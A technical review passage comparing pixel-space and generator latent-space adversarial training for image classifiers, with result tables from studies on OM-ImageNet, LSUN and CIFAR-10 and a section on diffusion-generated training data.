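Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, compare two ways of making a training image g(w) with label y harder to classify:

Pixel perturbation: max of ℓ(f(g(w) + δ), y) over δ with ‖δ‖∞ < ε

Latent perturbation: max of ℓ(f(g(w + λ)), y) over λ with ‖λ‖∞ < η

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, ε limits the change to each pixel value, and η limits the change to each latent coordinate. Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, minimises the sum of the two maximal losses. Each image therefore gives two training examples, one with changed pixels and one with a changed latent vector.

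We can expect pixel training to improve latent robustness more reliably than latent training improves pixel robustness. Since r_unc ≤ r_in ≤ L·r_Z, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant, r_Z is at least r_unc/L. Pixel robustness therefore guarantees some latent robustness, but only to steps too short to move the image beyond the pixel budget. Latent robustness gives no lower bound on r_unc. In the two-pixel example, pixel training reduces the classifier's weight on the unused pixel, but latent training never changes it.

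### Images exactly in the generator's range

Lin and colleagues built a dataset called OM-ImageNet ("on-manifold ImageNet") for this comparison. They took 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN on the training photographs. StyleGAN turns a Gaussian vector into a "style code" w, then turns w into an image g(w). For each photograph, they searched for the w that gave the most similar image, as measured by pixel differences and LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a pretrained network. They then replaced the photograph with g(w).

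Every image in the dataset is thus exactly in the range of g, with a known latent vector. Pixel and latent attacks start from the same image, so reconstruction error can't make the latent attack look stronger, as it may have in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. The true class is less certain, because each image inherits its label from the original photograph. One StyleGAN also covers all ten groups, so a latent step could change the image's class. The codes w don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the limits of Fawzi and colleagues don't apply to distances between them.

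The classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, and the perturbation budgets were 4/255 for pixels and 0.02 for latent coordinates. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the test images. The three pixel attacks are a single gradient step, PGD with 50 steps, and PGD with momentum. An image counts as correct in the "worst of three" column only if the classifier labels it correctly under all three attacks.

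| Training | Clean | One-step pixel attack | PGD on pixels | Worst of three | PGD on latent codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.72% | 2.59% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel perturbations | 73.31% | 48.02% | 38.88% | 38.80% | 7.23% |
| Latent perturbations, one step | 80.77% | 17.15% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 20.19% |
| Latent perturbations, five steps | 78.10% | 21.68% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 27.53% |
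| Both | 77.96% | 49.12% | 37.86% | 36.66% | 20.53% |

Training on pixel perturbations gave a little robustness to latent perturbations, and training on latent perturbations gave almost no robustness to PGD on pixels. This fits the expected asymmetry, but accuracy at one budget can stay the same even if the smallest pixel perturbation that causes an error grows, as long as it remains within the budget. Such growth may have occurred here, because latent training raised accuracy under the one-step pixel attack from 2.6% to as much as 21.7%.

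Training on both kinds of perturbation gave accuracy 1 percentage point lower than pixel training alone under PGD, and 2 points lower under the worst of three attacks. Under the latent attack, its accuracy was 7 points lower than that of five-step latent training. Its advantage is clearest if the attacker may choose either kind of perturbation. Based on the figures in the table, at most 20.5% of images would then be classified correctly after training on both, 7.2% after pixel training and 0.1% after five-step latent training.

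The balance was less favourable with TRADES than with ordinary adversarial training. Adding latent perturbations to TRADES raised accuracy under the latent attack from 8.9% to 26.8% but lowered accuracy under PGD on pixels from 46.1% to 42.6%.

TRADES, a better form of pixel training, doesn't close the gap either. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the same images. TRADES reached 47.8% accuracy under PGD on pixels, 9 points above ordinary pixel training, but only 10.0% under the latent attack, a gain of less than 3 points. The two papers' results for TRADES differ by 1 to 2 points under these two attacks, by 2.5 points on clean images and by almost 9 points under an attack that adds artificial fog, so small differences between methods mean little.

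Training on both latent and pixel perturbations also helped against some attacks that weren't used to train any of the networks. Accuracy under the fog attack was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after pixel training and 22.4% after five-step latent training. Under Euclidean pixel perturbations, it was 51.4%, compared with 42.0% after pixel training and 5.9% after five-step latent training. Training on latent perturbations can therefore improve robustness to pixel changes when the training also includes pixel perturbations.

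### A generator with noise inputs

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, found that robustness to latent perturbations transferred much more to pixel perturbations. They also used StyleGAN, but their attack changes both its style variables, which control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and its noise variables, which add fine detail at every layer. The attack continues until the classifier makes an error, with no limit on the distance between the original and changed images. For training, they kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps and mixed them with an equal number of clean images.

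The table gives results for an Inception-v3 network that sorts LSUN photographs into ten kinds of scene. Perceptual training limits the size of perturbations, measured as a distance between network features instead of pixels.

| Training | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN perturbations | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixel perturbations | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% |
| Perceptual perturbations | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% |

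The 6.3% for pixel training is close to the 7.2% on OM-ImageNet, but the two studies' results differ for latent training against pixel attacks. A network trained only on StyleGAN perturbations kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD on pixels, while the latent training of Lin and colleagues gave at most 0.25%.

The noise variables may explain the difference. They form a separate noise image for every layer, so the attacker can change fine detail almost independently at each position. This resembles a pixel attack far more than changing a style code does. Training with style changes alone and then attacking the pixels would test this explanation. The PGD attack may also have been too weak, and the table has no AutoAttack results to rule this out.

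The retrained network's 78.4% accuracy must depend on a limit on the number of attack steps or on the use of images made to fool another network. The original network scored 0% under the StyleGAN attack because the attack runs until it finds an error, and an unlimited new attack on the retrained network would probably reduce its accuracy to nearly zero as well.

The labels are reliable. Three workers judged each of 4,800 attacked images, and their majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of them. The match rate was 98.7% for images with changed style and 99.7% for those with changed noise. Both rates are higher than in the searches of Song and colleagues.

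Poursaeed and colleagues also tested a classifier with certified robustness to Euclidean pixel perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on images with changed noise and 21.7% on images with changed style. The certificate still holds for small pixel perturbations, but the result adds to the evidence that robustness to pixel perturbations transfers poorly to latent ones.

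### Real images that the generator only approximates

Classifiers have to label real photographs, which are rarely in a generator's range, so Lin and colleagues tested their networks on the original photographs behind OM-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 67.2% for the network trained on clean images, and from 78.0% to 74.7% for the one trained on both kinds of perturbation. Under a PGD attack on pixels, the network trained on both had an accuracy of 34.6%, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on pixel perturbations. Training on both therefore kept most of its benefit on real photographs.

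However, all of these networks were trained only on the generator's versions of the photographs. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on the originals, which would also be needed to find out whether latent training helps with real photographs. One column of the published results also probably contains a copying error. Under an attack that limits the sum of pixel changes, each of the four adversarially trained networks has the same accuracy, to two decimals, on the originals as on the generator's versions.

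Lau and colleagues ran the missing kind of experiment on real CIFAR-10 images. Their joint attack changes the latent vector and the pixels of the same image:

max of ℓ(f(g(g⁻¹(x) + λ) + δ), y) over λ and δ within their budgets

This requires an invertible generator, and they used a normalizing flow, a network made entirely of invertible steps. It has as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values, and it reproduces every image exactly. Their full method also blends pairs of training images and attacks the blend, so the perturbation is effective against the image the network trains on.

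The table gives results for a ResNet-18. Except where noted, the pixel budget in training was 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD on pixels | AutoAttack | Elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.69% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 29.61% |
| Pixels | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% | 45.16% |
| Pixels, budget 16/255 | 68.91% | 52.78% | 47.32% | 47.09% |
| Pixels, TRADES | 82.86% | 53.88% | 48.87% | 54.73% |
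| Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, with a GAN | 82.77% | 45.01% | 34.08% | 56.72% |
| Joint, with a GAN | 76.43% | 47.04% | 43.10% | 39.35% |
| Joint, with a flow | 82.75% | 53.15% | 47.47% | 59.67% |
| Joint, with a flow and blending | 83.16% | 53.68% | 47.58% | 59.74% |

On these images, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training had lower clean accuracy than pixel training and lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack. Lau and colleagues attribute the loss to the GAN, which can't reconstruct the images exactly. Results with the joint attack partly support this explanation, since replacing the GAN with a flow raised clean accuracy by 6 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.

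But the flow differs from a GAN in its range as well as its accuracy. A GAN with few latent coordinates can produce only a small part of image space, whereas a flow can produce every image, so r_in equals r_unc. Lau and colleagues say that their flow satisfies an "exact manifold assumption", meaning that every image has a latent vector. This is true, but such a generator doesn't keep perturbations on any low-dimensional manifold. The latent budget only determines how far the attacker can move in each direction of image space. To isolate the effect of reconstruction error, one could train on the GAN's reconstructions with pixel perturbations only and compare the result with pixel training on the originals.

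A larger total budget alone doesn't explain the benefit of joint training, because pixel training at 16/255 reached almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack but had 14 points lower clean accuracy. However, TRADES, which perturbs only pixels, did slightly better than joint training under AutoAttack, with similar clean accuracy. Adding the joint attack to TRADES raised its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.23 points, to 49.10%. The flow therefore helps much more against elastic distortions than against the strongest pixel attacks.

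The joint attack is also a weak test. It can use any pixel perturbation within the budget and also change the latent vector, so a perfect version would lower accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack does. But the pixel-trained network kept 45.71% accuracy under the joint attack and 44.71% under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results include no attack on the latent vector alone, so they don't show how much latent robustness each method gives. Lau and colleagues did run a latent attack on OM-ImageNet, where the full method's accuracy was 23.9% under that attack, 50.9% under PGD on pixels and 73.7% on clean images. It was more robust to both attacks than Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, but its clean accuracy was 4 points lower.

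### The effect on clean accuracy

Latent training raised clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points on OM-ImageNet, where ordinary training reached only 74.7%. The gains were much smaller where ordinary training was already accurate. In experiments by Poursaeed and colleagues, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10.

Some of the gain comes from the greater variety of training images rather than from the search for errors. Using only latent perturbations, the method of Lau and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2% to 96.9%. Accuracy reached 96.3% with random latent changes and 95.9% with blended images and no attack. Stutz and colleagues had found random latent changes ineffective on letters and digits, so the value of the search seems to depend on the data and the generator.

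Latent training can also reduce clean accuracy. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images found by the method of Song and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 97.8% to 96.4% on SVHN. They suggest that poor image quality caused the drop. Wrong labels are another likely cause, since people had rejected the intended class for a noticeable share of such images.

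Training on both latent and pixel perturbations raised clean accuracy on OM-ImageNet by 3 points over ordinary training. On real CIFAR-10 images, every method in the table that included pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 points, and adding latent perturbations didn't recover the loss. The pixel budget was twice as large on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference.

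### Diffusion models as a source of training images

Researchers now train the most robust pixel classifiers by sampling millions of images from a diffusion model, adding them to the training set and running ordinary adversarial training on the pixels. This method does not search the generator's latent space for errors. The diffusion model can learn from the same training images as the classifier, so the method needs no additional photographs.

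Huang and colleagues added a second use in February 2026. They pass a slightly noisy copy of each training image through a frozen diffusion model and record its internal activations, h_diff. The classifier receives the attacked image, and a small extra network p converts its activations, h_class, to the same format. Training then minimises

adversarial loss − 1.2 · cos( p(h_class), h_diff )

The cosine is largest when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so the classifier learns to produce activations for the attacked image that are similar to the diffusion model's activations for the original. After training, the classifier needs neither the diffusion model nor p.

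The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8/255. "Aligned" networks trained with the added cosine term.

| Generated images | Network | Clean | Clean, aligned | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 92.32% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
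| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy much more than alignment did. The rows also differ in network and length of training, so not all of the increase comes from the number of images. But doubling the training time with a million images added only 0.6 points to accuracy under AutoAttack.

Alignment helped most when the classifier was trained without generated images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 4 million generated images, alignment raised a ConvNeXt network's AutoAttack accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% and its clean accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30%. The benefit seems to depend on the diffusion model having learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues instead aligned the classifier with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a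 million generated images was 62.62%, slightly lower than without alignment.

The CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under attack was trained with 300 million generated images and has 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It still led RobustBench in April 2026. A modified version of this network, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still gives the 75.28% figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust model. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench was trained with 50 million generated images and had 42.66% accuracy under attack and 75.22% on clean images.

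Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% on clean images, about 6 points below the best ordinary network.

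All of these robust accuracies measure unconstrained robustness. They give the share of real test images for which the attacks found no error within a pixel budget, whether or not a generator could produce the perturbed image. The diffusion model supplies more starting images for training, but the attack may move them out of the model's range. Since r_unc ≤ r_in, robustness within a pixel budget also covers in-distribution perturbations, but it covers latent steps only if they keep the image within that budget. A network with 73.71% accuracy under pixel attacks may therefore still fail on most images under a latent attack, as the pixel-trained networks did on OM-ImageNet.
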